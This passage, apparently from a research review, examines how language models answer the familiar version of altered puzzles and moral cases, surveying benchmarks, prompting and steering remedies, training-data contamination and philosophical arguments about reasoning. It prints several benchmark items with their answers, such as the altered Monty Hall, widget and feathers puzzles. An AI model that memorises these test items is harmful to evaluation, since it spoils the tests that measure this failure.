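| Qwen3-235B | On | 97% | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | None | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Always on | 97% | 52% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94% | 69% | 66% |

With thinking on, the two Qwen models registered the altered condition almost every time but still got more than 60% of those runs wrong, so overlooking the edit doesn't explain these errors. Thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet registered the condition less often with thinking on. As the reasoning models worked through a problem, the share of their working that resembled the original solution tended to grow.

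The results need some caution because the 80 puzzles are versions of only ten ideas, so one or two ideas could account for much of a difference. The models also all date from early 2025 or before. The judge may count a model as having registered a condition when the model has only copied the question at the start of its working. Jang and colleagues note that they didn't identify which part of the training causes the behaviour.

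Newer models can correct a text without saying so. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed an essential element from definitions of technical terms and asked models whether the result was correct. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one such definition after supplying the missing element in its reasoning, which described pages being loaded into memory "only when they are referenced". This is a good reason to look at how a model restates the question, not just at its answer.

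In 78 cases in the same study, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. That isn't enough to show that reasoning makes the problem worse, because when several other models are tested, one may reject a definition by luck. A fair comparison would also count the cases in which only the reasoning models caught the mistake.

A model may raise a doubt in its working and then drop it for reasons other than habit or recall. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on interactive visual puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The models often formed a wrong belief in the first steps. They questioned that belief in their working at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%. These puzzles have no famous originals, and the wrong beliefs were about what was on the screen. Models can evidently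 hold on to an early mistake whatever its source, so a tester needs to check where it came from. If the first wrong step contains a detail found only in the famous original, recall is the likely source.

A model's written working may not be what produces its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by deleting steps from models' working. For a medical question about a cancer patient with ringing in the ears, Claude Opus wrote two steps, and removing either one left its answer unchanged. If the question was easy, that may only mean that the model could answer without the steps. Still, a tester can't assume that a sentence in the working caused the answer just because it comes before the answer. A stronger test is to change the working. For the dead-trolley case, one could insert "The five are already dead, so pulling the lever saves nobody" and see whether the verdict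 changes.

### Failing where there is no famous original

Some failures look like carry-over errors but occur on questions that have no well-known original. The best-studied example is the "Alice in Wonderland" problem from *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2024). Models are told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must say how many sisters her brother has. If she has six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

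Most of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, gave the right answer less than 40% of the time, and many never did. GPT-4o did best, at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. These figures are averages over four versions of the problem that differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters. Each model answered each version at least 30 times with each prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

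To check that the models had the necessary skills, the researchers kept the first sentence of the problem but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored near zero on the original problem did well on all of these questions, and the large swings in their scores mostly disappeared. The researchers also chose numbers that gave the same right answers as the original problem, so the models probably didn't fail it because an answer such as seven was too rare. However, none of the new questions requires a model to see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which is the step that the original problem depends on.

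Reasoning models did better on average, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers in the problem. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, although it scored 97% on a standard test of much harder mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 94% on that mathematics test and 0.3% on the friends problem. Two closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied much less and averaged above 70% on three versions, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen similar problems in training. They also note that their problems are similar to one another, so the results may not hold for other kinds of simple question.

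Someone testing altered variants can change numbers that shouldn't affect the answer. The dead-trolley case, for example, has the same answer with five, six or eleven corpses. If a model fails with five and passes with six, a result from a single version is weak evidence about the effect of the word "dead". But five is the number in the famous story, and any other number makes the text less familiar, so a model that fails only with five may be recalling the original. The tester can make the same change in the context-shifted control, where five has no special status. If the model's answers also vary with the number there, that suggests it is unreliable in general.

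An experiment in the same study comes close to testing recall directly. Nezhurina and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which scored near zero on the Alice problem, and trained it further on examples made from the same template. Its score rose to nearly 100% on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed on a closely related problem that mentioned both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem, showed the same pattern although the researchers had not trained it. They suspect that the problem had leaked into its training data, but this is less certain than the Llama result because a month is a short time for that to happen.

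Because the researchers controlled what Llama learned, they could attribute the change to the added examples. A tester could use the same approach to produce a carry-over error on purpose by inventing a riddle, training a small open model on many pages discussing it, and then giving an altered version to both that model and a copy that wasn't trained on those pages. If only the trained model gave the original riddle's answer, learning the riddle must have caused the error. The test would show how many repetitions are needed to produce the error in a small model, but it wouldn't prove that recall explains a particular failure of a large commercial model.

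### Looking for the cause inside the model

With open models, researchers can also look for recall in the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. Hong and colleagues collected these lists for questions that mostly need reasoning, such as "What is (5 + 2) × 3?", and questions that mostly need memory, such as the capital of the United States. They averaged the lists in each group and subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average. The result, called a "direction", can be used to score any new question. The score is higher the more the model's representation of the question resembles that of a reasoning question.

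They did this with open models of seven to nine billion parameters from four families. The direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in English and Chinese. In two of the models, the scores also correlated strongly with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75).

To test whether the direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it to each model's internal numbers as it answered, a technique called steering. On reasoning questions from a broad knowledge test, steering towards reasoning raised Gemma 2's score from 29% to 45% and Llama 3's from 24% to 34%, but Mistral's by only one point. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, scores rose by one to four points.

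Hong and colleagues then compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which consists of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K templates. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered scores on the changed problems more than on the originals, and weak steering slightly raised the GSM8K scores. They conclude that the models may have been trained on GSM8K and partly answered it from memory. That would fit the other evidence of recall, although steering that disrupts the model could also lower scores more on a harder set of problems.

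Hong and colleagues picked out 184 questions that Llama 3 had got wrong and whose internal score didn't match GPT-4o's rating. Steering the model towards the matching side on each question raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Because every answer started out wrong, accuracy could only rise. The gain has to be compared with the effect of steering in a random direction before it can count as evidence that this direction matters.

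Nabi (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, correctly sorted 99.75% of 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. But a simple program that looked only at which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly. The direction might therefore mark whether a text looks like mathematics or trivia. Hong and colleagues' results hold across many subjects, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

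Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further to solve mathematics problems. A direction computed from the new version separated the two groups just as well, but its average cosine similarity with the old direction was about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Researchers would therefore have to find the direction again for each version of a model.

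Steering doesn't always work as well as it did for Hong and colleagues. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) looked for directions that distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, and steered along them on 256 test problems. In one setting, steering corrected three wrong answers and made seven correct ones wrong, and no setting gave a reliable improvement. This doesn't refute Hong and colleagues' result, because these directions represent something different from the one they found. But it shows that a direction can be associated with correct reasoning even when steering along it doesn't reliably improve the reasoning.

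*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how QwQ-32B's internal representations changed as it worked on puzzles from Mystery BlocksWorld, a version of a block-stacking task whose actions have misleading names. The model's representations of the renamed actions became more abstract and depended less on the words' usual meanings. This suggests that a reasoning model can adapt to a problem instead of only retrieving a solution. But renaming the actions only disguises the original puzzle, so the result doesn't show that the model would adapt as well to an altered variant.

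Researchers could test whether recall causes carry-over errors by computing Hong and colleagues' score for an altered variant and for its context-shifted control, which needs the same reasoning. If recall is the cause, the variant should score closer to memory questions than the control does, and steering the model towards reasoning should correct its answer to the variant more often than steering it equally strongly in a random direction.

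## Reducing the error, and how often current models make it

Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of commercial models don't have. Users can change the prompt or turn on thinking mode, and developers can change the training. Most of the evidence on these remedies is from 2024 and early 2025 models.

### Warnings and worked examples

The fullest comparison of prompts meant to reduce the error uses RoR-Bench (short for "recitation over reasoning"), Yan and colleagues' collection of altered Chinese puzzles. About half of its 158 text puzzles are mathematics, mostly school arithmetic, and the rest are reasoning puzzles. The 23 models tested averaged 73% on the originals and 21% on the variants. Some of the strongest, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored more than 60 percentage points lower on the variants.

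The real drop may be smaller, because GPT-4o marked the answers. On Malek and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-4o seems to have rejected most right answers to altered versions. If it did the same here, it lowered the scores on altered versions in particular. Comparisons between prompts are safer, since the same model marked the answers in every condition.

Yan and colleagues put a notice before each problem saying that its wording was correct and asking for a literal reading. The notice raised the average score on the variants from 21% to 26% but lowered the average on the originals from 73% to 70%. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell the most, from 82% to 44%. Some models became too strict about wording. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned what "fair" meant and gave no definite answer. The reported drop in the gap between originals and variants, from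 52 points to 47, compares variants with the notice to originals without it. With the notice on both, the gap is about 44 points, but part of that improvement comes from lower scores on the originals.

The team also tried worked examples, which show the model a problem and its solution before the real question. Some prompts gave the original version of the altered puzzle in the question. Others gave one or five other altered puzzles from the collection. The table shows the percentage of right answers for nine models.

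| Model | Originals | Variants, no help | Variants, notice | Variants, notice and solved original | Variants, five other solved variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 27 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81 | 27 | 37 | 41 | 38 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 22 | 29 | 38 | 33 |
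| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74 | 21 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 21 | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82 | 21 | 32 | 35 | 33 |

On average across these nine models, the notice alone added about 8 points, the solved original alone added about 5, and the two together added 12.5, so their effects roughly add up. One solved variant added about 4 points, and five added about 10. The solved original helped a little even though it showed the model the old answer, perhaps because the model could compare the two texts. With the original, its solution and the notice all in the prompt, o1 still got half of the variants wrong.

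Worked examples are of little use outside a test, because choosing them requires knowing which original a question resembles and that it has been changed, and recognizing this is the hard part. A model that sees five altered puzzles in a row can also infer that it is being tested on altered puzzles. Testers who use such examples should also put the same five before the original puzzles, to see whether the model starts finding changes that aren't there.

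The gains were largest on the 32 problems with no solution. Without help, the nine models got between 3% and 14% of these right. The notice improved all nine models' scores, by 11 points on average, even though it could have misled them by implying that a solution exists. Adding one worked example of another unsolvable problem brought the average gain to 27 points. GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. The example shows that "no solution" is an acceptable reply, so some models probably made many of their errors because they assumed every question has an answer.

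Prompts that encourage a model to identify the puzzle could make the error more likely. RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of image problems, mostly from well-known optical illusions. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o got 87% to 91% of the originals right but only 15% to 19% of the variants, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 63% of the originals and 38% of the variants. The researchers read the replies and found that the three OpenAI models were much more likely to describe which illusion the picture came from. Many prompting methods ask a model to summarise a problem or retrieve relevant knowledge before solving it. The researchers warn that, although this helps with standard cases, it makes a changed detail easier to lose.

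### A prompt made of prohibitions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a much longer warning. Their prompt tells the model to read the problem twice, state what it asks and list what it gives, then solve it step by step and check the result against the question. It also forbids the model to use outside knowledge or memorised solutions, assume anything unstated, adopt a "standard" interpretation that the text doesn't give, or skip steps. If something is missing, the model should name it instead of guessing.

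| Model | Variants right, ordinary prompt (%) | Variants right, long prompt (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 4.7 |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 | 5.4 |

The average gain of 6.6 points is only a little larger than the 5 points that Yan's team got from a two-sentence notice, although the models and puzzles differ. The researchers also mention an improvement of about 10% for the closed models but don't give a figure for each one.

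Some of the gain may not carry over to new puzzles. The team strengthened the prompt whenever a test problem exposed a new kind of failure, and if those problems included the 149 variants, the prompt is partly fitted to them. The figures also cover only variants, so performance on the originals may have fallen, as it did with Yan's notice.

The ban on outside knowledge is a mistake for many puzzles. In the variant about the condemned man, the lions haven't eaten for three days, and a reader has to know that lions can live that long without food. A model that obeyed the ban couldn't use that fact. The ban on memorised solutions only works if the model can tell when it is using one.

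### Does thinking mode help?

On Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, GPT-4o scored 30% and o3 scored 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%. They attribute both improvements to "thinking". o3 is clearly better than GPT-4o at these puzzles, since it solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But the two models also differ in their training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from thinking.

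Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is a fairer test, and the results are less encouraging. In Yan and colleagues' tests, thinking helped more with the original puzzles than with the altered ones. On the originals, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 77% to 80% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 74% to 82%. On the altered versions, Claude scored 27% without thinking and 25% with it, and Gemini scored 21% and 24%. Jang and colleagues found that thinking made two Qwen models much worse on altered puzzles. Written reasoning also made GPT-4o less likely to adapt to one wording of Ong's swapped prisoner's dilemma.

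*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 150 prompts that need hardly any working ("DNR" stands for "don't reason"). They include references to documents that don't exist, sums with contradictory numbers and questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. None is an altered version of a famous puzzle, so a wrong answer isn't a carry-over error. But as with many altered variants, a person can usually answer them in a sentence.

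In one prompt, a recipe requires 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the remaining 80 mL equally, so each should use 40 mL. But the prompt then gives the frosting's amount as 70 mL, and the question is how much the glaze uses. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output identified the conflict early, but it wrote more than 29,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) trying to resolve it. After the researchers told it to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens. Another prompt includes a question about the colour of stage curtains but no clue to the answer. A smaller model of the same kind wrote over 27,000 tokens and repeated one passage 120 times, while GPT-4o answered correctly in 300 tokens.

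In the main results, which limit responses to 1,000 tokens, GPT-4o got 59% of the 150 prompts right without special instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking got 40%, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each got about 1%. The limit probably explains much of this, because a model still working at 1,000 tokens gets cut off before it answers. When the researchers removed the limit and gave the models instructions, such as not to answer unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average.

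The design also favours GPT-4o in other ways. Bamgbose and colleagues looked for prompts on which reasoning models wrote far more than a model without a thinking mode, then used GPT-4o as the baseline. Some marking rules reward brevity rather than accuracy. For example, any attempt to answer the 25 "redundant" questions counted as wrong. The team also found that longer replies were less often right, but this doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model may write more on questions that are harder for it.

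Thinking less didn't help either, at least for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that got 39% of the prompts right at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 41% at high. The best scores on altered puzzles still come from models that think before answering, such as o3, which had the smallest gap in Malek and colleagues' test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *The Riddle Riddle*. A model's training therefore seems to matter more than whether thinking is turned on. Someone testing a new model should run it with thinking on and off where possible, set a generous length limit, and count unfinished replies separately from wrong ones.

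### Training on altered cases

A developer can also train a model on altered cases. A higher score on similar cases wouldn't prove that the model reads more carefully, because it might only have learned to answer that type of question.

Yan and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, will easily fix the error. The method needs some successes to learn from, and models still scored far lower on the variants than on the originals even when a problem counted as solved if any one of five attempts was right. But a developer could have the model make hundreds of attempts, or train it on correct solutions written by people, which doesn't require the model to succeed first.

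To find out what a model had learned, a training study would have to hold back whole kinds of edit. For example, it could train on variants that change a number or remove a trick, and test on variants that reverse the goal. cpldcpu's collection includes a reversed Monty Hall problem, in which two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a car. The contestant should keep the first door, which hides the remaining car two times in three. According to cpldcpu, most models instead gave the strategy for winning the donkey. The study should also test the original puzzles, because a model trained only on variants might learn that the famous answer is always wrong.

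### Scores from one generation to the next

Scores from different tests aren't comparable, but several studies tested an earlier and a later model from the same company on the same variants. The table lists results from Yan and colleagues (Chinese puzzles), Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (logic puzzles), Malek and colleagues (trivialised puzzles) and *The Riddle Riddle* (riddles with the trick removed).

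| Variants | Earlier model | Right (%) | Later model | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese puzzles | GPT-4o | 21.3 | GPT-4.5 | 26.6 |
| Chinese puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 |
| Logic puzzles | GPT-4o | 29.5 | o3 | 59.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4 |
| Trivialised puzzles | GPT-4o | 19.6 | o3 | 74.2 |
| Trivialised puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.5 |
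| Trivialised puzzles | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 |
| Riddles without the trick | GPT-4.1 | 46.1 | GPT-5.4 | 43.3 |
| Riddles without the trick | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0 |

The later model did better in every row but one, and several of the gains are large. The exception is GPT-5.4, which did no better than GPT-4.1 on the riddles, although the researchers say that it ran without thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranges from 22% to 46% depending on the collection, so an error rate means little without the name of the test. cpldcpu also describes consistent improvement on Misguided Attention but gives no figures.

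None of these tests includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, or Gemini 4, so they don't show how often those models make the error. Extrapolating from earlier models would be unwise, because the error rate on the riddles fell from 53% to 14% between two versions of Gemini Pro but hardly changed over a similar step between OpenAI's models.

### How published variants get into training data

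A model can also score better on a public test because it learned the test during training. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where an altered puzzle can appear in several places. Misguided Attention has been on GitHub since May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone copy it. By February 2025, other GitHub users had made 19 copies of the project, and a directory of open-source software has republished its whole introductory page, including the prompts. Deleting the original now would not remove the prompts from the web.

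That page also includes some answers. cpldcpu has written "Definitely not a candle" below the riddle "I'm tall when I'm young, and I'm taller when I'm old. What am I?" Yan and colleagues put their questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, as did Bamgbose and colleagues. Papers usually print a few examples with their solutions. People post the funniest failures on social media, where others explain the right answer. A company that trains on its users' chats may pick up the puzzles people paste in and the corrections they make to its replies. A developer can also add known failures to the training data, as Fraser suspects OpenAI did with his transparent-door version of the Monty Hall problem.

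Once a variant is familiar enough, it has its own well-known answer. If a model says not to pull the lever because the five people are already dead, it may have read the question carefully, or it may have learned the answer to that version of the trolley problem.

Altering the variant again can help tell these apart. One question in cpldcpu's collection is whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of steel is heavier. The familiar question compares equal weights, but here the feathers weigh more than twice as much. If a tester swaps the units so that the steel is heavier, a model that has learned "feathers" as the answer to the trick version will be wrong. The trolley case could be changed so that a newspaper has wrongly reported the five people on the track dead. A model that has learned to leave the lever alone might do so here too.

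### Refreshing a test set

The simplest way to refresh a set of altered puzzles is to fill in a template with new numbers, and a program can produce thousands of versions this way. In an old puzzle, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and 100 machines also take 5 minutes to make 100. Misguided Attention changes the puzzle so that 50 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. Each machine then needs 50 × 5 / 5 = 50 minutes per widget, so 100 machines take 50 minutes to make 100 widgets. In a new version, 40 machines could take 6 minutes to make 8 widgets, so 80 machines would take 40 × 6 / 8 = 30 minutes to make 80.

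A tester can catch a model that has memorised "50 minutes" by changing the numbers, but catching one that has learned how to solve this particular variant requires a new kind of edit. For example, the puzzle could say that 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, as in the original, but that 95 of the 100 machines are broken. The remaining five need 100 minutes to make 100 widgets.

Many people can produce more varied questions than one writer can. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, asked students in a graduate course on AI for five questions each that looked easy for people but that the leading models of about October 2025 got wrong. They received about 287 and kept 235, after removing duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. For each one, they recorded the expected answer, the conditions for a correct reply and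 the common mistakes, using the students' chats with the models and suggestions from at least three annotators. The questions aren't altered classics, but the method would work for those too, with the original's answer listed as a common mistake.

Like Malek's team, Santelmo and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed. Some of those failures happened by chance, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt, and a newer model's higher score partly reflects this selection. Santelmo and colleagues have put their questions on Hugging Face, so this set will need replacing too.

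A tester can slow this down by publishing only a few examples from a set. When a new set replaces the old one, the tester can publish the old one in full so that others can check the earlier results. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, so a higher score on the new one may not mean that models have improved.

An older model can help check whether the two sets are equally hard, as long as its training ended before either was published. Suppose it gets 40% right on both the 60 published variants and 60 new ones, which suggests that they are about equally hard. If a newer model then scores 90% on the published variants and 60% on the new ones, it has probably learned some of the published answers. With 60 questions in each set, the margin of error is about 15 points on the newer model's 30-point difference and about 18 points on the older model's comparison, so a gap of only 10 points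 would be weak evidence. An open model is the best choice for the older model because the tester can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw or change a model that it offers only as a service.

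## Judging what a failure or a pass shows about philosophical reasoning

Suppose a tester runs new variants alongside the originals and a model fails half of the variants. People draw large conclusions from such results. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, quote a user who took errors on altered surgeon riddles as proof that "AI is still at the point of pure regurgitation". When a later model passes the same riddles, other users conclude that it really reasons. Writing out the premises of these arguments makes their mistakes easier to see.

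### Failing a variant and reasoning about the original

A common argument starts from a single failure:

1. A model that worked out the answer to the original would also get an equally easy variant right.
2. This model got the variant wrong.
3. So it didn't work out the answer to the original.

The rule about equally easy variants has exceptions. A model might work out the original but fail the variant because it mistakes the edit for a typing error or makes a careless mistake. A failure therefore makes it more likely that the model did not work out the original, but doesn't prove it. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a related argument, which concludes only that a failure should lower our confidence that a model has some ability.

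Some invented numbers show how far one failure should move us. Suppose it is equally likely that a model recalled its answer to the original or worked it out. Suppose also that models that recalled it fail the variant 80% of the time, and models that worked it out fail 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model recalled its answer is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

If the wording is so unclear that models that worked out the original also fail half of the time, the probability that a failing model only recalled the original is just 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The same calculation works for a pass, which with the first set of numbers raises the probability that the model worked out the original from 50% to 80%. But if the variant has been online for a year, models that only recall may have learned its answer too. If they pass 70% of the time, a pass raises the probability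 only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Even if a model didn't reason about a particular puzzle, it may still be able to reason. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't work it out when asked, but may still be able to work out 13 × 17. A model could likewise recall an answer when it has one and reason when it doesn't.

A general method and memorised answers can exist in the same network. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. After a network had developed a general method, the sums it had memorised earlier still interfered, so it did worse on new sums than the method allowed. Its scores recovered once further training had removed the memorised sums. These networks only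 did addition, so the finding shows that interference is possible but not that it causes a chatbot to fail a riddle.

A model may also be able to do the reasoning for some puzzles and not others. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on Malek and colleagues' context-shifted controls than on their variants, but it did little better than chance on Beyer and Reed's fully disguised Einstein puzzle. Anyone who claims that a model reasons, or that it only recalls, should therefore specify on which problems.

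### Changing one feature of a case

Another argument says that carry-over errors matter especially in philosophy:

1. Philosophers test a principle by changing one feature of a case and asking whether the verdict should change.
2. To do this, one has to answer the changed case and not the familiar one.
3. A model that makes carry-over errors often answers the familiar one.
4. So such a model is bad at a skill that philosophy needs.

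Moving from the lever to the footbridge tests the principle that one should always do whatever leaves the fewest people dead. The principle fits most people's verdict on the lever but not their refusal to push the man off the footbridge, so either the principle or the refusal is wrong. Anyone who defends the refusal has to say which feature of the case justifies it. Because the two cases differ in more than one feature, philosophers construct cases in between.

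| Case | Must the trolley hit the one person to save the five? | Does the agent push anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | No | No |
| Loop | Yes | No |
| Footbridge with a trapdoor | Yes | No |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes |

In the trapdoor case, a switch drops the large man from the footbridge onto the track. Someone who objects to pushing him but not to dropping him seems to care about the push itself, while someone who objects to both may care about using his body to stop the trolley.

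A carry-over error would be hard to spot here. A model that answered the usual footbridge case instead would refuse to open the trapdoor and say that one may not use a person as a means. A philosopher who compared its two answers might conclude that the model treats pushing the man and opening the trapdoor as morally equivalent. Only a stray phrase, such as "pushing him to his death", would reveal that the second answer did not take the trapdoor into account. The argument is therefore strong for famous cases, which philosophers also vary most often.

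Most of the evidence that models answer the familiar case instead of the altered one comes from riddles and mathematical puzzles, so it is weaker evidence about philosophy in general. A riddle with its trick removed is easy once the reader notices the change. In the trapdoor case, the model must also judge whether the change matters. A model that overlooks the change can't make that judgment, and one that notices it may still judge badly. So failing on riddles is some evidence that a model will have trouble with philosophical cases, but passing shows only that it can do the easier part, which is noticing the change.

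The way philosophers ask questions can also hide or prevent the error. They often put two cases side by side and ask about the difference, so a model doesn't have to notice an unannounced change. Moral cases don't usually end with "How is this possible?", a question that encourages a model to look for a trick.

An altered riddle is only a few sentences long, while the detail that matters in a patient's file may be on the seventh page. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests of moral competence for using scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features, and for scoring verdicts instead of reasoning. A model could do well on such tests and still miss what matters in a real case.

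A better test of the philosophical skill would use unpublished pairs of moral cases that differ in one feature, without pointing out the difference in the prompt. Some of the differences should be irrelevant, such as the colour of the trolley, because philosophers also need to see when a difference doesn't matter. A model that treats every change as important would fail those pairs.

### Answers that the training data explains

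People who distrust a right answer often point to where the model learned it:

1. The model's training data contains many discussions of the case.
2. Those discussions explain why it gives the answer it does.
3. If the training data explains an answer, the answer is no evidence of ability.
4. So the model's answer is no evidence of ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments from a model's history "etiological". They mainly discuss whether language models have minds, but their reply also applies to the narrower question of ability. The origin of an answer makes ability irrelevant only if accepting an explanation from training means rejecting one from ability, and the explanation from training is the better one. They doubt that these conditions usually hold.

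Explaining a model's answer by its training doesn't rule out reasoning, because training could also be how the model acquired the ability to reason. Similarly, the lectures a student attended explain why she can solve equations, and nobody takes them as evidence that she can't. Sometimes the best way to predict the next word is to reason, as in completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", although that sentence is so famous that a model could have memorised the ending.

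Explaining an answer by the model's training is not obviously better either. "It was trained to predict text from the internet" is consistent with any answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't predict which one a model will give. The hypothesis that a model matches surface patterns does predict failures on altered versions, but it needs separate evidence, because a model with the same kind of training might have learned a general method.

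This reply succeeds against the general claim that an answer learned from text can't show ability, but a right answer to a famous original is still weak evidence of ability. If thousands of pages give the same puzzle with the same answer, a model without the ability would be right nearly as often as a model with it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Haas and colleagues, who call the moral version of this difficulty the "facsimile problem": one can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

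A new question helps show whether a model is reasoning, but it is hard to say how new it has to be. Changing the names in a story is a minor variation, and Grzankowski and colleagues say that people who attribute success to earlier exposure should be able to say how much novelty would satisfy them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes a model that has seen the test questions from one that has seen many similar questions. After three school mathematics problems of one type, the fourth may still take reasoning, but after 10,000 the next may take only practised pattern completion. That distinction is useful, but practice alone doesn't count against ability, since we would call a philosopher who had worked through 10,000 thought experiments an expert. The important test is whether the model's skill extends to a kind of edit it hasn't practised.

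### Failing despite having the ability

Defenders of a model can explain away a failure like this:

1. A system can have an ability and still fail a test because of something else, such as the way the test is set up.
2. The model's failure may be of this kind.
3. So the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they do with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

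The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because any failure *may* be a lapse and the same argument would excuse a model with no ability at all. Firestone's examples show how to test the excuse by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that appeared to float without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Researchers also suspected that a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability for language.

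Machines can also fail because they lack the ability being tested. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, but the best network was no better than chance after a million. The shapes and the two possible answers were simple, so the networks probably didn't fail because the test was unfair. The study dates from 2018 and is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a fair test can confirm a missing ability.

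Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's ability. The table applies these to altered cases, with examples and remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The test demands an additional skill or form of reply | A one-word reply leaves no room to say that the question looks misquoted | Let the model add a comment |
| The model can't compute enough | A length limit cuts off the working before the answer | Raise the limit or turn on thinking mode |
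| Another process interferes | The stored answer to the original displaces the right one | Use a context-shifted control |

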